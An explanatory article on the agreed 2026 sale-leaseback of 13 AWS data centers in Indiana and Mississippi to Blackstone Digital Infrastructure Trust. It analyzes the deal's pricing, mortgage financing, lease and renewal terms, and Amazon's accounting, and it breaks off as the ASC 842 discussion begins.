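# The Sale and Leaseback of 13 Amazon Data Centers to a Blackstone Trust in 2026

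## The deal, the parties and the basic terms

On 16 November 2026 Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, a property company that trades on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker BXDC, said it would buy 75.1% of two joint ventures with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Together the ventures will own 13 new data center buildings in Indiana and Mississippi. Amazon will keep the other 24.9%, and AWS will rent back all 13 buildings and keep running them. BXDC is managed by the investment firm Blackstone and had never bought a property before.

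BXDC set out the terms that morning in an 8-K, the form listed US companies use to report important events. According to secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), a machine-written summary of the filing, BXDC gets a controlling interest, and the announced $5.0 billion value covers the whole portfolio, including Amazon's share. Some press accounts, including Rojas's *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (2026), apply the $5 billion to the 75.1% stake alone, which overstates the value of BXDC's stake by about a third.

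### How a sale-leaseback works

Amazon, like Microsoft, Google and Meta, is a hyperscaler, a company that runs data centers at very large scale. Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers is called capital expenditure, or capex. A company pays for these assets up front but spreads the expense over the years it uses them, so a building that costs $100 million and lasts 40 years might reduce profit by $2.5 million a year. Rojas reports that Amazon expects capex of about $220 billion in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of about $200 billion. The whole $5 billion portfolio is a little over 2% of that (own arithmetic), so the sale can pay for only a small part of Amazon's building program.

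In a sale-leaseback, an owner sells a property and rents it back from the buyer. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a warehouse. It sells the warehouse to an investor for $100 million and signs a lease at $7 million a year. The company gets its money back and stays in the building, but it now owes rent every year, and the investor keeps the building when the lease ends.

The AWS lease is triple net, which means that the tenant pays property tax, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. If those costs come to $2 million a year on the warehouse, the tenant pays $9 million in all and the landlord keeps the full $7 million in rent. If the tax bill doubles, the tenant pays the increase. The landlord's income is therefore unusually steady, and the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *数据中心出表、永久资本入场 黑石与亚马逊50亿美元售后回租局* (2026), likened Blackstone's side of the deal to a bond backed by a technology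 giant. The comparison fits the rent, but a bond repays a fixed sum when it matures, whereas when the lease ends BXDC and Amazon will have 13 buildings whose value depends on the market.

Property investors usually express a price as a capitalization rate, or cap rate, which is the first year's net income divided by the price. The warehouse earns $7 million on a price of $100 million, so its cap rate is 7%. At a 5% cap rate, an investor would pay $140 million for the same rent. A higher cap rate therefore means a lower price, which favors the buyer. BXDC reports an initial cap rate of 7.0%, which 金融界 translates into about $350 million of net operating income a year for the whole portfolio.

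BXDC shares that income with Amazon, because the buildings belong to a joint venture, a company in which BXDC holds 75.1% and Amazon 24.9%. There are two such ventures, presumably one for each of the two campuses. If a venture of this kind owned the warehouse, BXDC's share of the $7 million would be about $5.26 million and Amazon's about $1.74 million, before interest on any loan the venture had taken out. Amazon therefore pays rent as the tenant and, as a minority owner, has a claim on about a quarter of what is left after the venture's costs.

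BXDC is a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that owns property and must, under US law, pay out at least 90% of its taxable income to shareholders. In return, a REIT generally pays no corporate income tax on the income it distributes. The payouts leave little to reinvest, so a REIT that wants to grow has to keep selling shares or borrowing.

### The buildings, and what Amazon keeps

Nine of the buildings are in northern Indiana, which brokers count as part of the greater Chicago data center market, and four are in Mississippi, according to Rojas. BXDC calls northern Indiana the fastest-growing part of that market, according to secwatch.observer's summary, but BXDC is not a neutral judge because it was explaining its first purchase to shareholders. *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres* (Dina, 2026) notes that BXDC's statement does not name the two campuses. The Indiana campus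 cannot be AWS's $7 billion project in Wheatfield, because AWS broke ground there on 12 November, four days before the announcement, and the buildings in this deal are already standing. Wheatfield belongs to a wider Amazon program in northern Indiana that Rojas puts at $33 billion, so the nine Indiana buildings are only part of Amazon's development there.

The 13 buildings have a combined IT capacity of 647 megawatts, which is the power their servers, storage and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling. The average is about 50 megawatts per building (own arithmetic), though individual capacities may well differ.

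BXDC is buying powered shells, which Dina describes as buildings with power connections that the tenant fits out. The sale therefore transfers the buildings and their electricity supply to the joint ventures, but not the servers, their chips or the network equipment. AWS keeps operating the sites.

Amazon has separately looked for outside owners for chips. *AWS продаст Blackstone два кампуса ЦОД и тут же арендует их* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, mentions an earlier AWS decision to move about $8 billion of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips into a company created for the purpose and lease them back. So Amazon keeps the servers in the sense that BXDC is not buying them, but Amazon may not own every machine in its data centers outright.

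The public accounts do not make clear who will own the expensive power and cooling equipment that a working data center needs in addition to its building and servers. This includes transformers and switchgear to lower the grid's voltage, batteries and generators to keep the site running during a power cut, and chillers, pumps and pipes to remove heat. If AWS fits out the shells, as Dina's definition implies, then most of this equipment should be Amazon's. But the term "powered shell" is used loosely in the trade, and one developer's shell may include equipment that another leaves to the tenant. Rojas uses both "powered shells" and "data centers", and a reader could take the second to mean complete facilities. The figure of 647 megawatts does not settle the question, since a building can have a rated IT capacity from its design before anyone has installed a chiller.

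Amazon probably keeps most of the cooling and electrical equipment, but this reading relies on the usual meaning of a phrase rather than on an equipment list. Those systems make up a large part of the cost of a finished data center, so BXDC is getting much more for its money if the $5 billion covers them than if it covers only the structures and the grid connection. However, it would also be getting assets that need replacing long before the buildings do.

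The buildings are new but finished, so Amazon has already paid to build them and carried the risk of delays and overruns. The sale returns money to Amazon after construction. Rojas's description of sale-leasebacks of this kind as shifting the upfront cost of construction to an outside investor therefore doesn't quite fit this deal.

### The buyer

Blackstone (2026) announced on 13 May that BXDC's initial public offering (IPO) would sell 87.5 million shares at $20 each, and trading began the next day. That made $1.75 billion, and the banks running the offering had an option on further shares that would bring the total to $2.0 billion. They seem to have used all or nearly all of it, because Nick Pell, BXDC's chief executive, put the gross proceeds at $2 billion on Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's second-quarter earnings call (2026). It was the largest "blind pool" IPO by a REIT on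 record, according to *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Completes Initial Public Offering* (2026) by Simpson Thacher, which is also Blackstone's law firm on the Amazon deal. A blind pool raises money before it has picked anything to buy, and Blackstone had yet to identify a purchase at the time of the IPO, according to Bisnow's *Blackstone's Data Center REIT Hits Its $1.75B Initial Target In Debut* (2026).

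Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) has a narrow strategy of buying newly constructed, "stabilized" data centers that, by its description, already produce income. A stabilized building is finished and has its tenants in place, so the owner does not have to build it or find a first tenant. Rojas adds that BXDC looks for data centers worth between $250 million and $1.5 billion whose occupants are hyperscalers with strong credit ratings. The 13 buildings fit that range individually, at an average of $385 million each. Together they come to more than three times its upper limit, a large first purchase for a company with no other property.

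The buyer is BXDC, and its shareholders stand to gain or lose from the deal. Headlines that name "Blackstone" as the buyer blur the distinction between BXDC and Blackstone as a whole. By its own count, Blackstone had $1.3 trillion under management in June 2026, but that money belongs to many separate funds and clients.

### What each side said

In the statement that Dina quotes, Pell called the buildings "an attractive match for the deployment of our IPO proceeds", citing their quality, their tenant and their "basis" (roughly, the price BXDC pays for them). BXDC had held $2 billion of shareholders' money for six months without buying a building, so it is easy to see why it might be eager to invest. In an interview that Rojas quotes, Pell also said that the deal "creates a roadmap" for further purchases, from developers as well as from hyperscalers. BXDC went further and said that buying directly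 from hyperscalers doubles the market open to it, which is a forecast of how many hyperscalers will want to sell, based so far on one seller.

Amazon's stated purpose was much vaguer. According to Dina's report, Prasad Kalyanaraman, vice president of AWS Infrastructure, said that working with Blackstone lets AWS "continue expanding responsibly while keeping communities at the center of how we build". Ownership of the buildings seems to have little to do with the communities around them, since Amazon will occupy and run them either way. He did not mention money in the remark, so Amazon's financial motives have to be inferred from the terms of the deal and the company's circumstances.

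### Dates and closing status

BXDC announced the purchase on the same day as its third-quarter results, six months after its shares began trading. An announcement of this kind commits the parties to a sale, but the transfer happens only at closing. BXDC expects to close in the fourth quarter of 2026, subject to what Dina calls only "closing conditions". In the latest of these accounts, on 25 November, Rojas still described completion as due before the end of the year, so the deal is best treated as agreed but not yet closed. Closing should be easy to confirm, because a listed US company normally has to file another 8-K within four business days of completing an acquisition that is large for its size.

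The press accounts are also inconsistent about who owns the buildings before closing. Rojas writes in one place that the joint ventures own them and in another that the ventures are to acquire them, while Dina writes that the ventures "will own" them. A future transfer fits the financing better, because the loan that is to cover half of the purchase price becomes available only at closing. If so, Amazon still owns the buildings, and BXDC has no claim on any rent from them until closing.

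## The price and how it was financed

BXDC is paying $1.9 billion in cash for 75.1% of the ventures. The rest of the $5.0 billion is new debt and the equity that Amazon keeps. A report can therefore overstate what BXDC pays if it accounts for Amazon's stake but not the debt. Economía Digital's *Blackstone compra el 75% de dos centros de datos de Amazon* (2026) put the price of the 75% at 3.2 billion euros, which looks like three quarters of $5 billion converted at about $1.17 to the euro. *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash*, in the newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), gives the correct figure.

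### Where the money comes from

The parties arranged the sale through a "contribution agreement", which they signed on 11 November, five days before the announcement, according to Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Form 8-K* (2026). At closing, Amazon puts the buildings into the two ventures, one for each campus, and BXDC puts in $1.9 billion of its IPO proceeds. Subsidiaries of the ventures borrow about $2.5 billion against the buildings. The ventures then pay cash to Amazon, which also receives its 24.9% stake.

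| Part of the $5.0 billion | Amount | Who provides it | What Amazon receives for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recourse mortgages | about $2.5 billion | Lenders | Cash |
| BXDC's equity | $1.9 billion | BXDC, from its IPO | Cash |
| Amazon's equity | $0.6 billion | Amazon, as part of the buildings' value | A 24.9% stake |
| Total | $5.0 billion | | About $4.4 billion in cash, before costs, and the stake |

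The figures are consistent, since subtracting $2.5 billion of debt from $5.0 billion leaves $2.5 billion of equity, and 75.1% of that is $1.88 billion (own arithmetic). secwatch.observer's summary of BXDC's results filing includes transaction costs in the $5.0 billion but gives no amount for them. If they came to 1%, or $50 million, and the ventures bore all of them, Amazon would receive about $4.35 billion. The agreement also sets a minimum cash payment to Amazon, but BXDC does not state the amount in the 8-K.

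Amazon is giving up 75.1% of the buildings but collecting cash equal to about 88% of their value, because the ventures are also borrowing against the 24.9% that Amazon keeps. Amazon's share of the debt is about $0.62 billion, or half the value of its remaining stake. Adding the $3.76 billion value of the 75.1% brings the total to about $4.4 billion (own arithmetic).

The $3.75 billion that 金融界 expects BXDC to put in is the value of BXDC's share of the buildings before debt. The ventures' mortgages will cover about half of it, and BXDC can cover the rest with the $2.0 billion that its IPO eventually raised. 金融界 instead compares the $3.75 billion with the $1.75 billion that the IPO first raised, and concludes that BXDC must fill a gap of nearly $2 billion with debt or new shares, although the planned mortgages already provide that debt. The purchase will use nearly all of BXDC's IPO money,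 so any further purchase of this size will need new money.

### The mortgages

The loans are non-recourse mortgages, so if the borrower defaults, the lender can generally claim only the mortgaged property. Lenders usually make exceptions for fraud and similar misconduct. Suppose the buildings fall in value to $2.0 billion, the full $2.5 billion comes due, and the ventures cannot repay or refinance it. The lenders take the buildings, BXDC loses the $1.9 billion it invested, and Amazon loses its stake, originally worth $0.6 billion. The lenders are still $0.5 billion short, and they cannot pursue BXDC or Amazon for it.

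Such a default would be far worse for BXDC than for Amazon. BXDC would have almost nothing left, unless it had bought other properties by then. Amazon would still have the $4.4 billion it received at closing and would go on renting the buildings from whoever took them over. Its parent company, Amazon.com, guarantees the rent, but nothing in the 8-K suggests that it guarantees the loans. A large tenant normally gets the lenders to promise that it can stay after a foreclosure. BXDC does not describe such a promise, though Amazon very likely asked for one.

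A default looks unlikely while Amazon is paying rent. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, the loans would cost $150 million a year in interest, against first-year income of about $350 million. The buildings would also have to lose half their value before the debt exceeded it. At the starting rent, that would take a cap rate of 14%, twice the rate in this deal (own arithmetic). The risk is greater when the loans fall due and the ventures have to refinance them. If that happens in the eleventh year of a 12-year lease, a new lender will want to know whether Amazon plans to stay.

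Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust reports in the 8-K that lenders have signed a commitment letter for each loan, but it does not give the lenders' names, the interest rate or the maturity date. The interest rate matters because it determines how much of the 7.0% is left for BXDC's shareholders. Dina lists Morgan Stanley, CBRE Capital Markets, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Wells Fargo as financial advisers. Several of these firms also lend on property, but their role as advisers does not show that they lent on this deal.

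Other owners are borrowing against similar buildings. In the week of the announcement, *Blue Owl Preps $513M CMBS Data Center Deal* (Coen, 2026) reported that the asset manager Blue Owl was preparing a $513 million deal to finance a new data center in northern Virginia that Amazon leases. The deal would use commercial mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pass on the payments from property loans. BXDC's lenders could sell their loans to investors in the same way, although BXDC has not announced plans for this.

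The lenders' commitments have conditions, so the money is not yet certain. Either side can terminate the agreement if the deal has not closed by 31 December 2026, or by any extended deadline under the agreement. If one side fails to close when obliged to, the other can terminate and collect a $150 million fee, but nothing more. The fee is 3% of the portfolio's value but nearly ten times BXDC's third-quarter profit of $15.6 million (own arithmetic). It therefore gives BXDC a strong reason to close, but would be trivial for Amazon.

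### The price per megawatt

The $5.0 billion value is about $7.7 million per megawatt of IT capacity. 金融界 gives a range of $7 million to $12 million per megawatt for recent North American hyperscale deals, so this deal is near the bottom of that range. It also gives a figure of $5.8 million, but that divides 75.1% of the value by all of the megawatts. Dividing by BXDC's share of the capacity, about 486 megawatts, gives $7.7 million again (own arithmetic).

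Digital Realty, a large listed data center landlord, agreed in June 2026 to pay far more per megawatt when buying stakes in three Northern Virginia data centers from funds managed by Blackstone. Latham & Watkins (2026), Digital Realty's law firm on the purchase, gives a gross value of $7.8 billion for 288 megawatts. Hyperscalers with investment-grade credit ratings lease all three buildings. As with the Amazon portfolio, the gross value covers the whole buildings, and Blackstone states that it includes debt Digital Realty took over. Digital Realty paid $3.5 billion for a blended 64% of the equity, which implies total equity of about $5.5 billion and about $2.3 billion of debt and any similar obligations (own arithmetic).

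| | Amazon portfolio, November 2026 | Digital Realty purchase, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross value | $5.0 billion | $7.8 billion |
| IT capacity | 647 megawatts | 288 megawatts |
| Initial cap rate | 7.0% | over 6.5% |
| Value per megawatt (own arithmetic) | $7.7 million | $27.1 million |
| Initial annual income (own arithmetic) | $350 million | at least $507 million |
| Income per megawatt (own arithmetic) | $0.54 million | at least $1.76 million |

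The Virginia buildings cost 3.5 times as much per megawatt as Amazon's. They also bring in more than three times the income per megawatt, so the difference in cap rates explains very little of the price gap. The most likely reason for the higher rent is that the landlord supplies much more. The owner of a fitted-out data center has paid for the power and cooling equipment and recovers the cost through the rent, whereas the tenant of a powered shell usually buys most of that equipment.

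An older Blackstone portfolio in Northern Virginia gives an idea of how much a tenant may have to spend. CommercialSearch's *Blackstone Lands $550M for Data Center Portfolio* estimates the value of those properties at $1 billion, while AWS, which occupies them, intends to spend nearly $12 billion fitting them out. Permanent improvements alone account for nearly $3.4 billion of that, more than three times the properties' estimated value. The rest is presumably mostly for servers and other equipment that AWS could move or replace.

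金融界 includes cooling infrastructure among the assets in the sale, which conflicts with Dina's definition of a powered shell. Amazon's low rent favors Dina's version, because Amazon would probably pay something closer to the rents in Digital Realty's buildings if BXDC were getting a full set of cooling and electrical equipment. The sale could still include some equipment.

Rent is imperfect evidence here because the two sides in a sale-leaseback set the rent and the price together. Amazon could have asked for $6.0 billion and offered $420 million a year in rent. The same buildings would then have sold for $9.3 million per megawatt, still at a 7.0% cap rate (own arithmetic). A low price per megawatt therefore does not prove that the deal was a bargain. The cap rate is a better test because it measures the annual rent Amazon has promised per dollar of the price.

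### Whether the price was low

The price was somewhat low compared with recent deals. On Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's August earnings call, Nick Pell said that close to $30 billion of recent comparable deals had priced at cap rates in the low to mid 6% range. The $350 million of income from Amazon's buildings would be worth about $5.4 billion at 6.5% and $5.6 billion at 6.25%, so the agreed value is roughly $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion lower. Because Amazon keeps 24.9% of the buildings, it gives up only about $0.3 billion to $0.45 billion of that difference (own arithmetic).

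Pell did not list the deals in his prepared remarks, so it is hard to know how comparable they were. For instance, a buyer may accept a lower cap rate if the lease is longer or the rent rises faster. Transaction costs could also affect the comparison slightly. BXDC includes them in its $5.0 billion, and without them its cap rate would be a little above 7.0%.

Location is probably the main reason for the higher cap rate. In August, Pell described a strategy of buying in "tier 1 markets" and put vacancy in BXDC's target markets at 0.4%. Mississippi does not easily fit that description. 金融界 places both campuses outside the primary markets, although brokers count northern Indiana as part of greater Chicago. If Amazon leaves a building in Northern Virginia, many other potential tenants already operate nearby. The owner of four very large buildings in Mississippi may have to persuade a hyperscaler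 to come to the state, or sell to someone willing to take that risk.

金融界 counters that the real asset is 647 megawatts of grid connections, and that the buildings will easily find tenants as long as new connections take years to get. This is a serious point in 2026, but the first lease term ends around 2038, and a buyer would be unwise to pay a price that assumes connections will still be as scarce then.

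The length of the lease could also affect the price. BXDC can count on 12 years of rent, after which its income depends on Amazon renewing or another tenant moving in. A buyer with 20 years of guaranteed rent would take less risk and could pay more. Twelve years is still much longer than the average of about 4.2 years left on the leases in the older Northern Virginia portfolio, according to CommercialSearch. Neither Pell's August remarks nor the law firms' accounts of Digital Realty's purchase include lease lengths, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from this.

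Size is a weaker explanation. Pell spoke in August of "limited scaled buyers", meaning that few investors can make purchases this large, and a seller with few bidders may have to accept less. Yet Digital Realty's purchase had a larger gross value and a lower cap rate. That sale was unusual, however, because the buyer was an existing partner. Commercial Observer's *Blackstone Sells Three NoVA Data Centers to Digital Realty for $3.5B* notes that Blackstone and Digital Realty had formed a data center joint venture in December 2023. Digital Realty also paid $2.3 billion of the $3.5 billion in its own shares. The price is therefore better evidence of what one well-informed partner would accept in shares and cash than of what Amazon could have got from an outside buyer paying only cash.

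Timing may account for more. Buyers usually pay less for the same rent when borrowing becomes more expensive, so a deal in November might have a higher cap rate than similar ones earlier in the year. Pell said in August that volatility in debt markets could bring BXDC new deals. Other signs of strain from interest rates are hard to apply to data centers. Davis (2026), in *Blackstone Mortgage Trust Reports $327.6M Loss in Third Quarter*, reported that this separate Blackstone lender considered the damage from rising rates largely accounted for. Its losses came as it was cutting older office loans, which are very different from a mortgage on a new building leased to Amazon. If cap rates for data centers did rise during the autumn, 7.0% may have been close to the going rate by November, and Amazon gave up less than the August comparison suggests.

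BXDC had its own reason to hold out for a high cap rate. According to 金融界, BXDC's shares had fallen to $15.35 in early November, 23% below the IPO price, which made a low-yielding first purchase difficult to defend. The shares rose by more than 9% at one point on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently liked the news, but BXDC also published its quarterly results that morning, and some of the rise may have been relief that it had finally made a purchase.

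Amazon may have accepted a lower price in exchange for keeping some control. BXDC will manage the ventures, but Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust reports that Amazon must approve certain major decisions and that the agreement restricts transfers of each side's stake. A buyer would normally pay less for a building if its only tenant had to approve some of the owner's decisions.

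## The lease Amazon signed

The contribution agreement commits Amazon to lease all 13 buildings from the day the sale closes. If that happens in December 2026, the first term of 12 years will end in December 2038.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust gives 12 years as a weighted average, so the leases may not all end together. For example, if Indiana counted for twice as much as Mississippi, leases of 13 years in Indiana and 10 in Mississippi would also average 12. BXDC does not state in the 8-K whether each campus has one lease or each building has its own. Separate leases would let Amazon renew only the buildings it still needed. With one lease per campus, it might have to renew all nine Indiana buildings or none.

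Twelve years is a short lease for this kind of tenant. Hyperscale leases often run 15 to 20 years, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Virginia buildings that Digital Realty agreed to buy into in June have 15-year leases with rent rising 3.6% a year, according to Baxtel's *Digital Realty Buys Blackstone Stake in Three Virginia Data Centers*. Those terms help explain why Digital Realty accepted a lower cap rate than BXDC did.

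The lease fits the criteria in Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Company Presentation* (2026), published in August. BXDC was looking for leases of 10 to 20 years, with annual rent increases of 2% to 3% and an initial yield of 5.75% to 7% or higher. The Amazon lease has a term near the short end of that range and a yield at the top. One plausible reading is that Amazon got a shorter commitment by accepting a higher starting rent for each dollar it received.

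Under the triple-net clause, AWS pays the running costs and benefits from any property tax break. It may not cover every cost, because some triple-net landlords in the US still pay to replace a roof or repair the structure. In its August presentation, BXDC promised "limited" capital spending rather than none. New buildings should need little roof or structural work before 2038.

### The rent schedule

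BXDC does not give the rent in dollars in its 8-K. A 7.0% cap rate on $5.0 billion implies about $350 million in the first year, though rounding in those two figures allows a range of about $344 million to $356 million. The schedule below assumes that rent equals the ventures' net income, that every lease runs for exactly 12 years, and that the 2.75% increases compound. The last column also assumes that the mortgages are interest-only at 6% ($150 million a year), that the ventures have no other costs, and that payouts are in proportion to ownership.

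| Lease year | Rent, $ million | Total so far, $ million | Amazon's share after interest, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 | 50 |
| 2 | 360 | 710 | 52 |
| 3 | 370 | 1,079 | 55 |
| 4 | 380 | 1,459 | 57 |
| 5 | 390 | 1,849 | 60 |
| 6 | 401 | 2,250 | 62 |
| 7 | 412 | 2,662 | 65 |
| 8 | 423 | 3,085 | 68 |
| 9 | 435 | 3,520 | 71 |
| 10 | 447 | 3,966 | 74 |
| 11 | 459 | 4,426 | 77 |
| 12 | 472 | 4,897 | 80 |

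(All figures are own arithmetic.)

AWS would pay about $4.9 billion in rent over 12 years, close to the $5.0 billion value of the whole portfolio. The rent may still not recover the full investment by 2038, because much of it arrives years after BXDC and the lenders put up their money, and a dollar in 2038 is worth less than a dollar today.

After the ventures pay their interest, Amazon gets some of the rent back through its 24.9% stake, about $50 million in the first year and $770 million over the term (own arithmetic). This reduces its net payment in the first year to about $300 million. The money is a return on the $0.6 billion of property Amazon left in the ventures, not a discount on the rent.

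AWS's rent starts at about $45 per kilowatt per month, the unit data center landlords usually quote, and rises to $61 in year 12. Rent in Digital Realty's Virginia buildings is at least $147 per kilowatt per month (own arithmetic). AWS owes the full rent whether or not it fills the buildings with servers.

The fixed increase also exposes the owner to inflation. If prices rise 2% a year, the year-12 rent is worth $379 million in first-year dollars, slightly more than AWS pays at the start. At 4% inflation, it is worth $306 million. With Digital Realty's 3.6% increases, AWS would pay $516 million in year 12 and about $240 million more over the term (own arithmetic).

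### Who guarantees the rent

The tenant is Amazon Data Services, Inc., a subsidiary of Amazon. In its 8-K, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust identifies the guarantor of the rent as the listed parent company, Amazon.com, Inc. Rojas, citing a presentation that accompanied the announcement, reports that AWS guarantees the rent. The 8-K is a better source, and "AWS" is probably shorthand for Amazon as a whole.

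The difference matters because a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiaries' debts. If Amazon Data Services stopped paying in 2033, a guarantee would let the ventures demand the money from the parent, which also owns Amazon's retail and advertising businesses. Without one, they could pursue only the subsidiary, which might by then own very little. The rating agency S&P rates the parent AA, according to secwatch.observer, two steps below its highest rating.

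The mortgage lenders have even more reason to care, because their loans are non-recourse. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, explains that rating agencies won't rate bonds in this field higher than the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the rent allow, however carefully the lease is drafted. BXDC's ventures are taking out mortgages rather than issuing bonds, but a mortgage lender faces the same risk. A promise from Amazon.com should therefore make the loans cheaper than a promise from the subsidiary alone.

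That advantage could disappear if AWS were free to transfer the lease to a weaker company. If AWS transferred the Mississippi lease to a start-up in 2032 and Amazon.com's guarantee ended with the transfer, the lenders would depend on the start-up. Clifford Chance therefore recommends requiring the landlord's consent for any transfer outside the tenant's corporate group. BXDC does not describe the transfer rules in the 8-K, but its lenders are unlikely to have overlooked them.

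The guarantee covers the tenant's "payment obligations", which clearly include rent. It may not cover duties such as repairing a wall until the tenant owes money for failing to perform them. The guarantee also gives the owner nothing for the years after 2038 unless Amazon renews, because there would be no rent to guarantee.

### What AWS controls and what it gives up

As the only tenant, AWS can keep running the sites much as an owner would, choosing the servers, staff and customers. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, notes that a tenant responsible for upkeep can use its own team or one contractor across many sites, which gives it more control over operations. Some tenants instead hire an affiliate of the landlord to run the building. AWS is not doing that here, so the change of owner should make little difference to its cloud customers.

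Before the sale, Amazon could sell a building, mortgage it, or demolish it and build one better suited to newer chips. After the sale, those decisions belong to a venture that BXDC manages. Amazon should still be able to replace the servers easily, but demolishing a building would require agreement from both BXDC and the lenders, because the buildings secure the loan.

Amazon's approval rights over "major" and "fundamental" decisions let it block some of BXDC's plans, but probably don't let it force through its own. BXDC leaves the definitions of these terms to the joint venture agreement, but such lists commonly include a sale of the property, new borrowing and bankruptcy. Because one tenant pays the running costs, the manager of these ventures has little to do from day to day, so a veto over a few rare decisions could be valuable.

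Amazon would have conflicting interests in renewal talks, since it would want low rent as a tenant but benefit from high rent as a part-owner. Its interest as a tenant is far stronger, because an extra $100 million of rent would cost it about $75 million after it receives its share as an owner (own arithmetic). Joint venture agreements often bar a partner from voting on its own lease because of this conflict.

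If Amazon obtained the lenders' promise to let AWS stay after a foreclosure, that promise would be a non-disturbance agreement. Landlords and lenders typically accept the idea but negotiate the details (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

### What can happen at year 12

Amazon can extend the lease twice, by 10 years each time, for a total of 32 years. Secwatch.observer reports the split into two renewals, and the total matches the 32-year average that BXDC gives in the 8-K. Because Amazon decides whether to renew, BXDC cannot count on rent beyond the first term.

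If Amazon renewed both times and rent kept rising at 2.75% a year, it would pay about $485 million in year 13, $812 million in year 32, and $17.6 billion over all 32 years (own arithmetic). Amazon has committed to only the first $4.9 billion. The rest depends on whether it renews around 2038 and 2048, and on the renewal rent, which BXDC does not give in the 8-K.

The parties could have fixed the renewal rent in advance or tied it to the market. For example, a fixed rent for year 13 could be $485 million, the next step in the schedule.

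| Market rent in year 13 | If the lease fixes the renewal rent | If the renewal rent follows the market |
|---|---|---|
| $700 million | Amazon renews at $485 million | Amazon renews at $700 million |
| $350 million | Amazon leaves, or bargains for about $350 million | Amazon renews at $350 million |

(Illustrative figures, own arithmetic.)

A fixed rent favors Amazon, because it can renew only if that rent is below the market rate. In the first row, Amazon saves $215 million in one year, and about $2.4 billion over the 10-year renewal if market rents also rise at 2.75%. BXDC, as the majority owner, would lose about three quarters of that amount. With a market rent, the owners gain if rents have risen, and Amazon still pays less if they have fallen. The lease could also combine the two, for instance by charging the market rent but no less than the rent in year 12.

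Even a market rent needs a careful definition, because by 2038 AWS may have filled the shells with its own power and cooling equipment, and a working data center rents for far more than a shell. At the Virginia buildings' rate of $147 per kilowatt a month, 647 megawatts would rent for about $1.1 billion a year (own arithmetic). Amazon would want the appraiser to ignore the equipment it had installed, since otherwise it would be paying rent on it.

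Leaving would be expensive for AWS because, although it could take its servers, it would have to leave its permanent improvements behind and find another site with enough electricity. AWS is therefore likely to renew for any building that is still useful. But if it has too much capacity in 2038, it could choose not to renew at the weaker campus, and the ventures would have to find a new tenant.

Amazon and BXDC might also renegotiate before the term ends. BXDC will want a long lease in place when the ventures refinance their mortgages, and Amazon could offer to renew early in return for lower rent or money for upgrades. BXDC could refuse, knowing how much it would cost AWS to move. The outcome would depend heavily on how easily AWS could find electric power elsewhere, which is not yet known.

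### Terms missing from the 8-K summary

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust states that the leases will be "materially consistent" with a form of lease that it filed for its IPO, and it attached the contribution agreement to the 8-K. Those longer documents may settle some of the questions below. A form lease is only a template, however, and Amazon had enough bargaining power to change it. The renewal rent is probably the most valuable missing term, but several others could shift a lot of money between the two sides:

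- Amazon may have a right to buy the buildings back, or a right of first offer, under which BXDC must approach Amazon before selling to anyone else. A fixed purchase price would hand Amazon most of any rise in value. A purchase option could also stop Amazon from booking the deal as a sale under US accounting rules.
- A residual value guarantee would be a promise by Amazon that the buildings will be worth at least a set amount when the lease ends. If it had promised $4.0 billion and they were worth $3.0 billion, it would owe the difference. BXDC mentions only a guarantee of the lease payments, and it would have had good reason to advertise a further one.
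- Early termination would shorten the commitment. If AWS could leave after year 7 without a fee, it would owe only $2.7 billion in rent rather than $4.9 billion (own arithmetic). DLA Piper reports growing demand for such rights, and several tenants used them or withdrew from major leases in 2025, leaving developers with empty buildings. Some of these rights deal with construction delays, which hardly apply to finished buildings. A right to leave after a serious fire would be more ordinary.
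- Restoration duties decide what AWS must remove when it goes. A landlord might be glad to keep working generators and chillers, but 12-year-old equipment could also be obsolete and costly to clear out. The best clause for BXDC would let it choose.
- The power contracts may belong to AWS or to the ventures. Global Data Center Hub argues that the buildings' value after year 12 depends on them.

A physical connection to the grid is of little use to a new tenant without the right to draw power through it. If AWS holds that right and can transfer it to another site, BXDC could end up with 13 large buildings and no guaranteed electricity supply. If the right belongs to the property, it would stay there after AWS left, and it is what AWS's competitors most want.

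The contracts also carry costs. If servers used 80% of the 647 megawatts all year, at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $270 million before cooling, more than three quarters of the first year's rent (own arithmetic). Utilities often require large customers to pay for a minimum amount of power even if they don't use it. If the ventures held such a contract, they would need AWS to cover the payments, and they could still owe them after AWS left, with no rent coming in.

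## How the deal would appear in Amazon's accounts

Amazon will sell 13 buildings and keep using all of them, so its accountants have to decide whether the deal counts as a sale. If it does, Amazon removes the buildings from its balance sheet and records rent from then on. If it doesn't, Amazon keeps the buildings on its balance sheet and treats the $4.4 billion of cash as a loan. Amazon receives the same cash and pays the same rent in both cases.

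Amazon does not appear to have disclosed which treatment it will use. Amazon (2026) published its latest results on 29 October, 13 days before the parties signed the agreement. The first accounts that could cover the deal are the full-year accounts, which should come out in early February 2027. They may not mention the deal by name, because it is small for Amazon. *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, in Amazon's 2025 annual report, lists property and equipment of $357.0 billion after depreciation, and $5.0 billion is 1.4% of that (own arithmetic). For now, outsiders can only apply the accounting rules to the terms that BXDC has disclosed.

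### When a sale-leaseback counts as a sale

The rules are in ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases. Before using them, Amazon has to check that it does not control the two ventures. If it did, it would include their buildings in its own accounts and have no sale to record.

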